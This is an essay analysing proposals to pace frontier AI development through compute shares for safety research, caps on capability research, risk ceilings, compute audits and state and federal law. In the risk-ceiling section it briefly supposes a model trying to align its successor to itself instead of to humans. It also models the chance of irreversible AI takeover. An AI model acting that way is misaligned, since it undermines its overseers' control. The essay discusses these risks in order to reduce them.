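The AI Futures Project doesn't know which exceptions to publication would work best, so it would start with a floor of about 5 percent of compute. At that level, little would go wrong even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Companies would publish the results of every job they ran on this compute, and all the code except categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for more redactions case by case. The auditors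 would have complete records of the work and would make sure companies still published any capability progress. Once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress, the floor would rise to about 25 percent.

However, the auditors have to recognise capability progress to rule on a redaction, and publication was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. They would make it only for disputed redactions, which is much less work than classifying every experiment. But the workload would grow quickly if researchers asked for redactions in most of their work on production models.

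The AI Futures Project recommends that government and companies pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute for published safety research before anyone decides to slow AI development. It expects this pilot to have the greatest direct benefits of any it suggests. Even 5 percent would probably be an increase. Anthropic's estimate of its safety research for July 2026 comes to 3 percent of its total compute if research uses half of that total, and Anthropic doesn't publish all of its safety work.

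Companies could volunteer for a pilot, but a compulsory floor needs legal authority. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader of its post replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that passing a law and writing the rules would take four to six years. The floors would then arrive between 2030 and 2032, whereas the team's median forecasts for fully automated software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. Another reader pointed out that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 11 attacks. Four years is probably too pessimistic for an emergency, but having a bill already drafted would help either way.

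The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that it considers about as good as publication. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from the research in its frontier models, and the minimum share would change with the size of that gain.

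Researchers could then use production code freely, but the arrangement would depend entirely on the auditors' judgement and access. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, the testing organisation, describes how hard outside assessment is now. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors.

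Auditors who work inside the company would learn much more. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that such access is voluntary, and that a company could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to constrain training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to access. A publication rule also requires some inside access, because somebody must check that the company published everything it ran, but outsiders can judge the published work without the company's permission.

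### How much the floors would slow progress

The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of floors that begin at "Automated Coder", the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering. It used its own forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), and assumed that companies would use all of the remaining 5 percent for capability research. It also assumed that a chip-hour of published safety research would advance capabilities a fifth as much as a chip-hour of capability research, which makes the spillover from safety research worth another 5 percent. The effective capability share is then 10 percent, the same as under a 90 percent floor for customers and no safety floor.

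A LessWrong post, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified version of the same model to estimate how much a cut in research compute would slow takeoff, the period of rapid progress after automation. With a tenth of the compute, takeoff is about 6 times slower (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8), or about 5 times slower if the cut comes two years before Automated Coder.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because better software can partly make up for missing chips. Suppose a company cuts its research compute by a factor of k and progress becomes N times slower. The cut has two effects:

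- Research effort falls by a factor of k^ε, where ε measures how strongly research depends on compute.
- To reach the same capability with less training compute, the company needs software that is k/N times as efficient. Good ideas get harder to find as software improves, which slows research by a further factor of (k/N)^β, where β measures how quickly they get harder.

Multiplying the two effects gives N = k^ε × (k/N)^β, and solving for N gives:

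N = k^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

If new ideas never got harder to find, β would be zero and the slowdown would be k^ε. If they got harder extremely quickly, the slowdown would be the full factor of k, because software could not make up for the missing chips.

For most companies, the floors would cut research compute less than tenfold. A company that normally gives half its compute to capability research would go from 50 percent to an effective 10 percent, a fivefold cut. If a tenfold cut makes progress 6 times slower, the formula implies that a fivefold cut makes it about 3.5 times slower.

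That figure is probably too high for the floors, because the post compares two cases in which the company's compute has stopped growing. Under the floors, total compute and the amount used for capability research would both keep growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) accounts for this with a scenario in which compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Without floors, AI in this scenario takes 18 months to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. The table applies Gan's equations to the 70 and 25 percent floors with different amounts of spillover, and divides the period at the midpoint of Gan's capability scale.

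| Case | Effective capability share | Whole period | Lower half of scale | Upper half of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 50% | 18.0 months | 15.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Floors, no spillover | 5% | 33.1 months | 29.2 months | 4.0 months |
| Floors, spillover worth 5% | 10% | 28.2 months | 24.5 months | 3.7 months |
| Floors, spillover worth 12.5% | 17.5% | 24.4 months | 20.9 months | 3.5 months |

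The time gained from the floors depends heavily on the spillover assumption. They would gain about 15 months without spillover and about 10 with the assumed 5 percent. If safety research advanced capabilities half as much per chip-hour as capability research does, they would gain only about six months. Nobody has measured the spillover, and it would depend on how well publication worked.

### Where a constant share buys time

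The AI Futures Project itself objects that a constant percentage adds most of its time at low capability levels, where extra time is worth least. In Gan's equations, with spillover worth 5 percent, the floors add about ten months, more than nine of them in the lower half of the capability scale. The upper half, which has three quarters of the danger in Gan's full-speed scenario, takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9.

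Part of the reason is that progress is slow at the start and very fast at the end, so any proportional slowdown adds more months at the start. The rest is due to growing compute. The slowed company reaches the midpoint more than nine months late, with about three times the total compute it would have had if it had reached that point at full speed, so a fifth of the usual share is about three fifths of the usual amount.

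To keep research compute at a fifth of the full-speed amount at every capability level, the government would have to cut the effective capability share from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent by the midpoint, because the company would reach the midpoint almost 19 months late and its total compute would have kept growing. But the assumed spillover alone is 5 percent, so even banning capability research would not be enough. The government would also have to reduce the spillover, perhaps by moving compute from safety research to customers, or limit the growth of total compute. Raising the safety share as models become more capable would not solve this, because the spillover might grow with it.

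Extra time early on still has some value. The AI Futures Project notes that if companies are bad at preventing theft of their models, staying longer at low capability limits what rivals can steal. It also gives companies time to improve their security.

Another of the group's options would let companies use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A nine-month lag matters much more when progress is fast than when it is slow, so this rule would slow development most near the end. The group would choose either this rule or the compute floors, but a minimum share for published safety research could accompany the nine-month rule.

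### Risk ceilings instead of shares

The AI Futures Project would ideally like a limit on risk itself. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a given future period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and cap it at perhaps 1 percent per company per month.

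The 1 percent comes from a worked example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that a risk ceiling could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A total risk of 40 percent, spread over three companies and 18 months, comes to about 0.95 percent per company per month. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the monthly limit would fall to about 0.57 percent. Both limits are enormously high. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

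A ceiling would reward companies for reducing danger in ways that a compute share would not. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself instead of to humans, the sensible response would be to stop using the model until the company had fixed the problem. Under a compute floor, the company could keep using it and still comply. A ceiling would also give companies a reason to choose safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute, or to pay for expensive monitoring. Under a ceiling, a company with strong evidence of safety could move faster, which would leave more time to work with capable AI.

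The difficulty is that somebody has to estimate the risk. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. The AI Futures Project considers compute rules harder to abuse because they apply to every company equally. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could count chip-hours. This is a strong advantage, though it applies more clearly to the customers' floor than to the safety floor, where auditors would still have to judge redactions.

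The two kinds of rule also have different effects when safety research is less productive than expected. Gan points out that fixed shares keep development on the same schedule but leave more risk than planned, while a ceiling limits the risk by lengthening the delay. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about China would probably abandon the ceiling long before 52 months had passed.

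A monthly ceiling may also allow a high total risk. Gan's is about 1.6 percent per company per month. Three companies that ran at that limit for 30 months would together have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than in the full-speed scenario. They wouldn't necessarily run at the limit, especially early on, but a cap on total risk would be a better guarantee.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that a ceiling would reward long-run alignment research, since a company can meet this month's limit without it. That is a good reason to also require a minimum safety share. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz was most interested in the risk-based option and thought a minimum safety share could complement it, despite the "obvious problems pinning down what that means".

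### If several governments apply the rule

The group estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up. An agreement between the two countries could last for years or even decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail a deal in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would have time to test difficult rules such as risk ceilings and fix the ones that failed, whereas a country slowing down alone might get only one attempt.

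Each government would also want much deeper access, because neither would trust the other's reports. Under the deal, American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would operate inside the data centres where companies do AI research. Separate data centres would only run approved models for users. A floor for external inference would then be fairly easy to check, since inspectors could count the chips in each kind of data centre instead of classifying every job.

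The publication rule would expand from safety research to nearly all AI research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* uses models that reason in readable text to show how this would change companies' incentives. Many researchers think this readability helps safety, but each company has a reason to develop less readable methods in case its rivals do so first. If companies had to share their methods immediately, a company would gain little over its rivals by giving up readability. There would also be no need to separate safety research from capability research to decide what to publish.

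The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full publication, compared with 14 percent if researchers and auditors stayed inside sealed sites. A commenter on its scenario argued that researchers who freely shared their ideas produced most of the past progress in AI, so requiring publication could speed up the research the rule is meant to restrain. The group answers that governments would limit algorithmic progress directly, and that it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. The domestic minimum has a milder version of the same problem, since Chinese companies could read the published American work.

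Publication would lose most of its value as a test if governments merged their frontier companies into one international project. The project would have no competitors who could benefit from its discoveries, so it could publish capability research without losing an advantage. The governments would have to rely on auditors or a limit on capability research instead.

Governments would also need a way to agree on changes to the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers monitoring and retaliation in detail but has no decision procedures. Without them, a minimum share that is supposed to change with capability would be hard to administer, because the two governments could disagree about every adjustment.

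The longer an agreement lasts, the more dangerous its collapse becomes, because companies accumulate more compute that they could switch to capability research. Even under a domestic floor, a company that raised capability research from 5 percent of its compute back to 50 would have ten times as much compute for it overnight. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect for the international plan, in which total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes takeoff 5 times faster, then compared with a takeoff without the deal, one that began in 2033 would be 25 times faster, and one that began in 2040 about 600 times faster. A year of progress would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

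As a remedy, the AI Futures Project proposes that each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them if it detects cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a rival's data centres, because it would lose its own and cause enormous economic damage. Detecting the cheating could also take days, and the takeoff might be over by then.

Forethought leans towards freezing the growth of compute first and letting software improve slowly. This has drawbacks, since software advances leak more easily than chips, and larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones. But it would leave much less compute for a sudden restart. It would also keep compute growth from undoing a constant cap on capability research, so more of the delay would come when AI is highly capable.

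## Measuring and auditing how a company divides its compute

Any minimum on compute for safety research, or maximum on compute for capability research, depends on figures that outsiders have mostly lacked. Anthropic published one on September 17, 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

According to IT之家, Anthropic considers its July estimate of safety's share of research compute, 6 percent, conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which check for misuse. A looser count would give a much higher share for the same week. If mixed projects used a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, for instance, counting them as safety would raise the share from 6 to 16 percent.

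*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. If research took half of that, safety's 6 percent of research compute cost about $23 million for the week, or $1.2 billion a year at that rate. The half is a guess, so the true amount could be quite different.

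News reports disagree about what another of Anthropic's figures, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research, while EconoTimes reports it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. At least one outlet has probably mistaken the denominator.

A single week's figure shows that Anthropic can produce such an estimate, but it is weak evidence of how the company usually divides its compute. Suppose safety takes 10 percent of a company's research compute in three weeks out of four, and 2 percent in the fourth, when a large training run crowds out other work. The average is 8 percent, but a one-week estimate would give either 10 or 2. Anthropic also chose which week to publish. Nothing suggests that it looked for a flattering one, and it would probably have published a figure higher than 6 percent if it had. But a company with a target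 to meet would have a reason to pick its best week, so an auditor should either choose the dates or count every week.

Anthropic presented the estimate as a prototype measurement, not a promise. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said a company could, for example, reserve compute for safety or limit the share available to AI research agents. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean almost any percentage.

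The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is more detailed about law. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The list doesn't include a minimum share of compute for safety. Amodei also describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, highlights a training delay. A delay can free chips for safety research, but the company could just as easily use them for something else.

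### Converting one share into another

Multiplying a share of research compute by the fraction of all compute that goes to research gives the equivalent share of all compute. In Dean and Larsen's example company, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute and safety research takes at most 4 percent. Research therefore takes at most 68 percent, and one-third of that would be about 23 percent of all compute.

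The conversion depends heavily on how much of its compute a company uses for research:

| Research as a share of all compute | 6% of research compute, as a share of all compute | One-third of research compute, as a share of all compute | 25% of all compute, as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8% | 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 68% | 4.1% | 23% | 37% |

ptd's demand for 25 percent of all compute would therefore be fairly close to the one-third request at a company like the example. At a company that mostly serves customers, it would take up nearly all the research compute, unless the company moved chips from customers to research.

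The choice of denominator also affects how a company can meet a target. The example company could bring safety to one-third of research compute by cutting capability research from 64 percent of its chips to 8 percent, because safety's 4 percent would then be a third of the 12 percent used for research. Many supporters of slower AI development would welcome that cut, but it would give safety researchers no additional chips.

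A company can shrink its reported research compute by reclassifying work, but it could shrink its reported total compute only by hiding chips. Using total compute as the base does make ordinary business growth more expensive, because under a 25 percent floor a company has to add one chip for safety for every three it adds for customers. Total compute still seems the better base for a binding rule. A company could also publish safety's share of research compute, which would show whether safety was keeping up with the rest of the research.

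### From logs to a published figure

Dean and Larsen's verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular report that an outside auditor checks, has four steps.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. For research jobs, the log also links to the code and data, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any jobs or agents that the job started in turn. An auditor needs these links because an agent may launch many experiments from one short instruction. When customers use a model, the log records whether the output is later used in training. It also includes transcripts, except where the company has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

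Next, the company classifies the jobs and adds up the compute they used. Before adding, it has to convert different chips into a common unit, or the total will be misleading. Suppose safety researchers have 1,000 old chips, and everyone else has 3,000 new ones that are each three times as fast. Safety has 25 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, such as spare chips and new racks that it hasn't started using.

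Dean and Larsen propose that AI and human reviewers share the classification. Anthropic already uses a similar method to measure how much of its research AI carries out. IT之家 reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into 542 categories, and had Claude investigate how people and AI did the work. A separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. Using AI makes it practical to classify many jobs, but an auditor should check a sample by hand or use a different company's model, since Claude would be judging the company that trained it.

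The third step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. Besides the percentages, it would give the method, the chip conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the work classified as having little effect on capabilities. The company would select these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.

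Such a sample could catch large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capability research, a random sample of 30 would miss all of it only about 4 percent of the time. If a fiftieth did, one sample would miss it about 55 percent of the time, and three successive samples about 16 percent. These odds assume that a reader can recognise capability research from its description, which may be optimistic when the company writes the description.

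Finally, the auditor verifies the report. Lifland separates this into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims, and confirming that the company isn't using other compute hidden from the auditor. Logs mainly help with the first task. For the second, an auditor could compare the logged total with chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity use.

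Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks, even one that relies on safeguards and sets no share of compute. Otherwise, a company could switch off the safeguards on unmonitored chips. An indexed safety share is harder to enforce at first because it also needs an outside measurement of capability. Many governments and auditors would want that measurement anyway, though.

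Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and their experience so far suggests that giving evaluators inside access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed of Anthropic's research, not how the company divides its compute. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

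A compute split should be easier to publish than METR's evidence, because rivals learn little from knowing that a company uses 6 percent of its compute for safety. The project descriptions are more sensitive, because thirty every two weeks would give rivals 780 a year to read closely. A sensible compromise would let companies redact some descriptions, but never the totals, the auditor's error estimate or the list of unresolved discrepancies.

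### The line around capability research

The hardest judgements in this process are about how to classify work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that regulators or companies could share. They want a definition such that limiting the work it covers would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies change or redescribe their projects to escape it. They also want it to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

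Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all these aims. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety and for serving outside users, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes external access, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". What remains should be close to what Dean and Larsen count as capability work, including running models inside the company to help with experiments, data generation or training.

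Westover and Sheffield do not expect the definition to identify exactly which projects advance capabilities. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss a harmful one. They also consider small jobs negligible, so auditors could focus on the few projects that use most of the chips.

Mixed work counts as capability research because wrongly exempting it does more harm than wrongly including it. If an auditor wrongly exempts a training method that makes models better at following instructions, the company can develop it without limit, and other research teams learn to describe their projects the same way. If the auditor wrongly includes it, the company can still do the work, but has to draw on the same capped supply of chips as its other capability research.

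Strict counting could discourage some of the most useful safety research, which changes how a company trains its main models and often makes them more capable too. Under a tight cap, managers would have to choose between mixed projects and pure capability projects, and competition would push them to choose pure capability projects. Safety teams could end up doing mostly work that never affects the production models. An auditor could count a mixed project as, say, half capability research, but would have to justify the fraction for each project.

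Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, or for narrow product development, if the definition proves too hard to apply. Dropping the safety exemption would simplify auditing, but it would also put all safety research under the same limit as capability research, a strange result for a policy meant to reduce risk.

A safety floor needs its own list of eligible work, because research that does not advance capabilities is not necessarily safety research. An experiment on a better search menu, for example, could have no effect on capabilities and no safety value. The simplest arrangement has three categories: safety research with little effect on capabilities, capability research (including all mixed work), and everything else.

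### Why cap capability research

Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety research. Companies in other industries have met spending quotas by relabelling existing work, and a cap makes this harder. A company can count a project towards a safety minimum by showing that it helps safety, which is true of a great deal of AI research, but to exempt the project from a cap it has to show that the project does almost nothing for capabilities. A method that makes models more reliable would easily pass a lax version of the safety test but fail the capability test.

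In the example, the company could meet a 25 percent safety floor by relabelling as safety 21 of the 64 percentage points of compute it uses for capability research, without changing any of its work. To meet a 20 percent capability cap the same way, it would have to convince an auditor that most of its capability research had no effect on capabilities. Unlike a cap, a floor can also give companies a reason to run pointless experiments to fill a quota.

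A strict auditor could narrow this gap by refusing to count mixed work towards the floor. The cap's advantage therefore comes partly from strict definitions. But even with a strict definition of safety work, the auditor has to judge whether research is useful for safety, and people disagree about that more than about whether a training run makes a model stronger.

A cap also gives companies a greater incentive to hide compute than a floor does. Suppose a company with 100 units hides 10. Under a 25 percent safety floor, its apparent obligation falls from 25 units to 22.5, a saving of 2.5. Under a 20 percent cap on capability research, it could use all 10 hidden units for that research, plus 18 of the 90 visible to the auditor. The total would be 28 units instead of 20, a gain of 8, which is more than three times the saving under the floor.

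Nor does a cap guarantee more safety research. Dean and Larsen illustrate pacing with a company that cuts its capability compute from 66 percent to 20 (the totals include customer traffic that feeds back into training):

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
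| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points the company frees, 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research. Even that increase is optional, since the company would meet the cap if it gave customers all 46 points. A cap is mainly a way to gain time. To make sure researchers can use that time well, a government would also need a safety floor, perhaps a modest one with a strict definition.

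Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) by a year. They think a one-year delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

The effect of a cap depends on how much research relies on compute. METR attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. After allowing for that expansion, Tadepalli puts AI's contribution below half and concludes that this strengthens the case for restricting research compute.

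Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. Cutting C from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent would make progress about 1.7 times slower if labour stayed the same. But AI agents also need compute, and Dean and Larsen's cap includes models that a company runs internally for capability research. If the cap reduced total labour by the same proportion as C, progress would be 3.3 times slower. The more of the research AI does, the closer the slowdown should be to 3.3 times, because a capped company can keep its human researchers but has to run fewer AI ones.

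The cap covers experiments as well as large training runs because, Lifland warns, researchers can keep improving the software if a government delays only the training runs. Those advances would build up unused, and they could produce a sudden jump when training resumes, or other developers could steal them.

### How much an audit could miss

Companies could evade these rules by misclassifying work, by using compute held elsewhere, or by leaving compute out of the logs. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassification and outside compute, partly because neither requires an outright lie. Managers under pressure to meet a target may sincerely come to believe that a borderline project is safety work, or may send a project to a partner for reasons that look ordinary. Dean and Larsen therefore want the published reports to state that the company is not doing capability research in either of these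 ways. They expect such statements to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, though executives could still lie, and employees could deceive them.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic four-step process is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company would have too much to gain by cheating. They argue that additional auditing measures could "limit error to ~6%", even under significant pressure. They do not specify in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of. It is most likely a percentage of all compute, since the process tries to account for every chip-hour, but the alternatives lead to very different conclusions about a safety floor.

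| What the 6% is a percentage of | Actual safety share if the company reports 5% | Actual safety share if the company reports 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 0% to 11% | 19% to 31% |
| Research compute, at 68% of the total | 0.9% to 9.1% | 20.9% to 29.1% |
| The reported safety share | 4.7% to 5.3% | 23.5% to 26.5% |

If the error is 6 percent of all compute, an audit could not reliably distinguish a company that met a 5 percent floor from one that did no safety research. The audit would work much better for a 25 percent floor, because a company that reported 25 percent would be giving safety at least 19 percent. If the error is 6 percent of the reported share, both floors are easy to check.

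Companies have little reason to underreport their safety work, so the lower end of each range matters most. Under the most likely reading, a regulator would have to require a reported 11 percent to guarantee a real 5 percent, and a reported 31 percent to guarantee 25 percent. Frequent reports would not necessarily help, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over a year, but errors from deliberately misclassifying the same projects every time do not.

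This creates a problem for the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a floor of about 5 percent. Its publication requirement would help, since outsiders could examine the jobs themselves instead of relying on an estimate of the whole company's compute. An auditor could also verify that the company had run a specified list of large safety experiments, which is much easier than classifying everything else. This would confirm the amount of safety compute, and an error in the company's total would then change the calculated share only slightly.

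Caps allow fewer such shortcuts, because the auditor has to find all the capability research. Under a 15 percent cap, an error of 6 percent of total compute means that a company reporting 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The same error would matter even more under the AI Futures Project's 70 and 25 percent floors, which leave only 5 percent for capability research. A company that appeared to comply could be using 11 percent, more than twice the intended amount.

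### What the law can enforce

Dean and Larsen would start with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework but not to set aside compute for safety. A company could voluntarily add the disclosures and a minimum share of compute for safety to its framework. This would turn a public promise into a legal obligation, because California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

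The obligation would be weak, however. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expected to miss its promised share could lower it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, You reports, and one percentage point of that is $400 million a year. A company with such a budget could save far more by breaking its promise than the state could fine it, even if every two-week report counted as a separate violation.

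New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments industry publication The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Companies could promise a compute share in this second framework, but the fine for a first violation, up to $1 million, would deter them no more than California's.

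Promises about compute need more independent checking, which Illinois law could provide. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If a developer had written a compute share into its framework, an auditor might check it along with the rest. But annual audits are infrequent for a company whose compute doubles every six months, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, perhaps before the first audits are complete.

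Financial reporting could have larger consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in October 2026. A company that misleads its investors about something important can face lawsuits and regulatory action that cost far more than $1 million. At Anthropic's level of spending, a few percentage points of compute could well be important to investors.

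Securities law would be poorly suited to enforcing a safety share. It protects investors, who might prefer that a company spend less on safety and more on its next product. Financial auditors have no established method for deciding whether an experiment was safety research, and private companies don't file reports comparable to those of public companies.

Federal law could apply one standard to every company, but it is doubtful that any agency can now require companies to devote a set share of compute to safety, despite the AI Futures Project's confidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on national defence supplies, to make developers report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if the courts had accepted that use of the law, requiring a company to report a training run is much milder than requiring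 it to move a quarter of its chips. The White House has since published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei describes as having "advocated" steps similar to embedded evaluators, but this does not give evaluators the right to enter a company.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and one, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Their access could support compute audits even if Congress never agreed on a percentage of compute for safety.

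A federal law could also make matters worse if it blocked stronger state laws without replacing them. Mowshowitz thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By November, Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed, and also backed Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes. On that view, a company that had met its safety share could still have to pay for harm if it had been careless with a dangerous model.

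## Li Gan's model of how much to spend on safety, and when

An auditor can check whether a company devoted 5 or 25 percent of its compute to safety, but not whether either share was sensible. In a paper on allocating compute, Gan tries to work out how large the share should be and when the company should use it. Gan concludes that a company should do most of its extra safety research early, before its models become very dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of waiting until its models reach a capability threshold and then raising the share.

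### How the model works

Li Gan's model covers the period from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Each stronger AI model speeds up further capability research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous by the same proportion. Customers benefit from more compute and better AI models.

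A regulator chooses the division that gives the lowest chance of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The division may not reduce customers' service by more than a set amount or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

Three equations describe the compute and what it does for capability:

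- x + s + i = 1, where x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers.
- K(t) = e^(Gt), where K is total compute, t is time in months and G is the growth rate. Total compute starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so G is about 0.116.
- dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε, where F is capability, running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is its pace. The term xK is the compute used for capability research, φ(F) is the productivity of that research when the best model has capability F, and ε is how strongly the pace responds to compute.

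Gan sets ε at 1/2, so the pace rises with the square root of research compute. If the company halves x, the pace falls to (1/2)^(1/2), or about 71 percent of what it was. A company that did this from the start would finish in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay would be 4.1 months rather than 7.5 because total compute keeps growing, so a slowed company has more chips when it reaches each later level.

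Safety knowledge, S, grows at this rate:

dS/dt = σ × [1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 0.05)]

Here σ, the productivity of safety research, is 0.086 in the baseline. With 5 percent of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. At that share, half of what the company learns comes from studying the models it already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent therefore increases the monthly reduction only from 8.3 to 13 percent.

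The danger at any moment is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

λ is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not already happened. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which lasts as long as the company stays at that level. The second, k(F), is the danger of each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If safety knowledge halved λ throughout, H would fall to 0.69 and the probability to 50 percent.

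### Where the numbers come from

In the baseline, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of research compute, somewhat more than the 6 percent Anthropic estimated for July 2026.

Gan takes the baseline probability of catastrophe, 75 percent, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. This and the other risk figures are judgements from a scenario, not estimates. Gan treats the example's risk ceiling as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, and chooses the productivity of safety research, σ, that reduces the probability to the 40 percent the group supposed. The value of σ, on which nearly everything else depends, is therefore based on a guess about what regulation could achieve.

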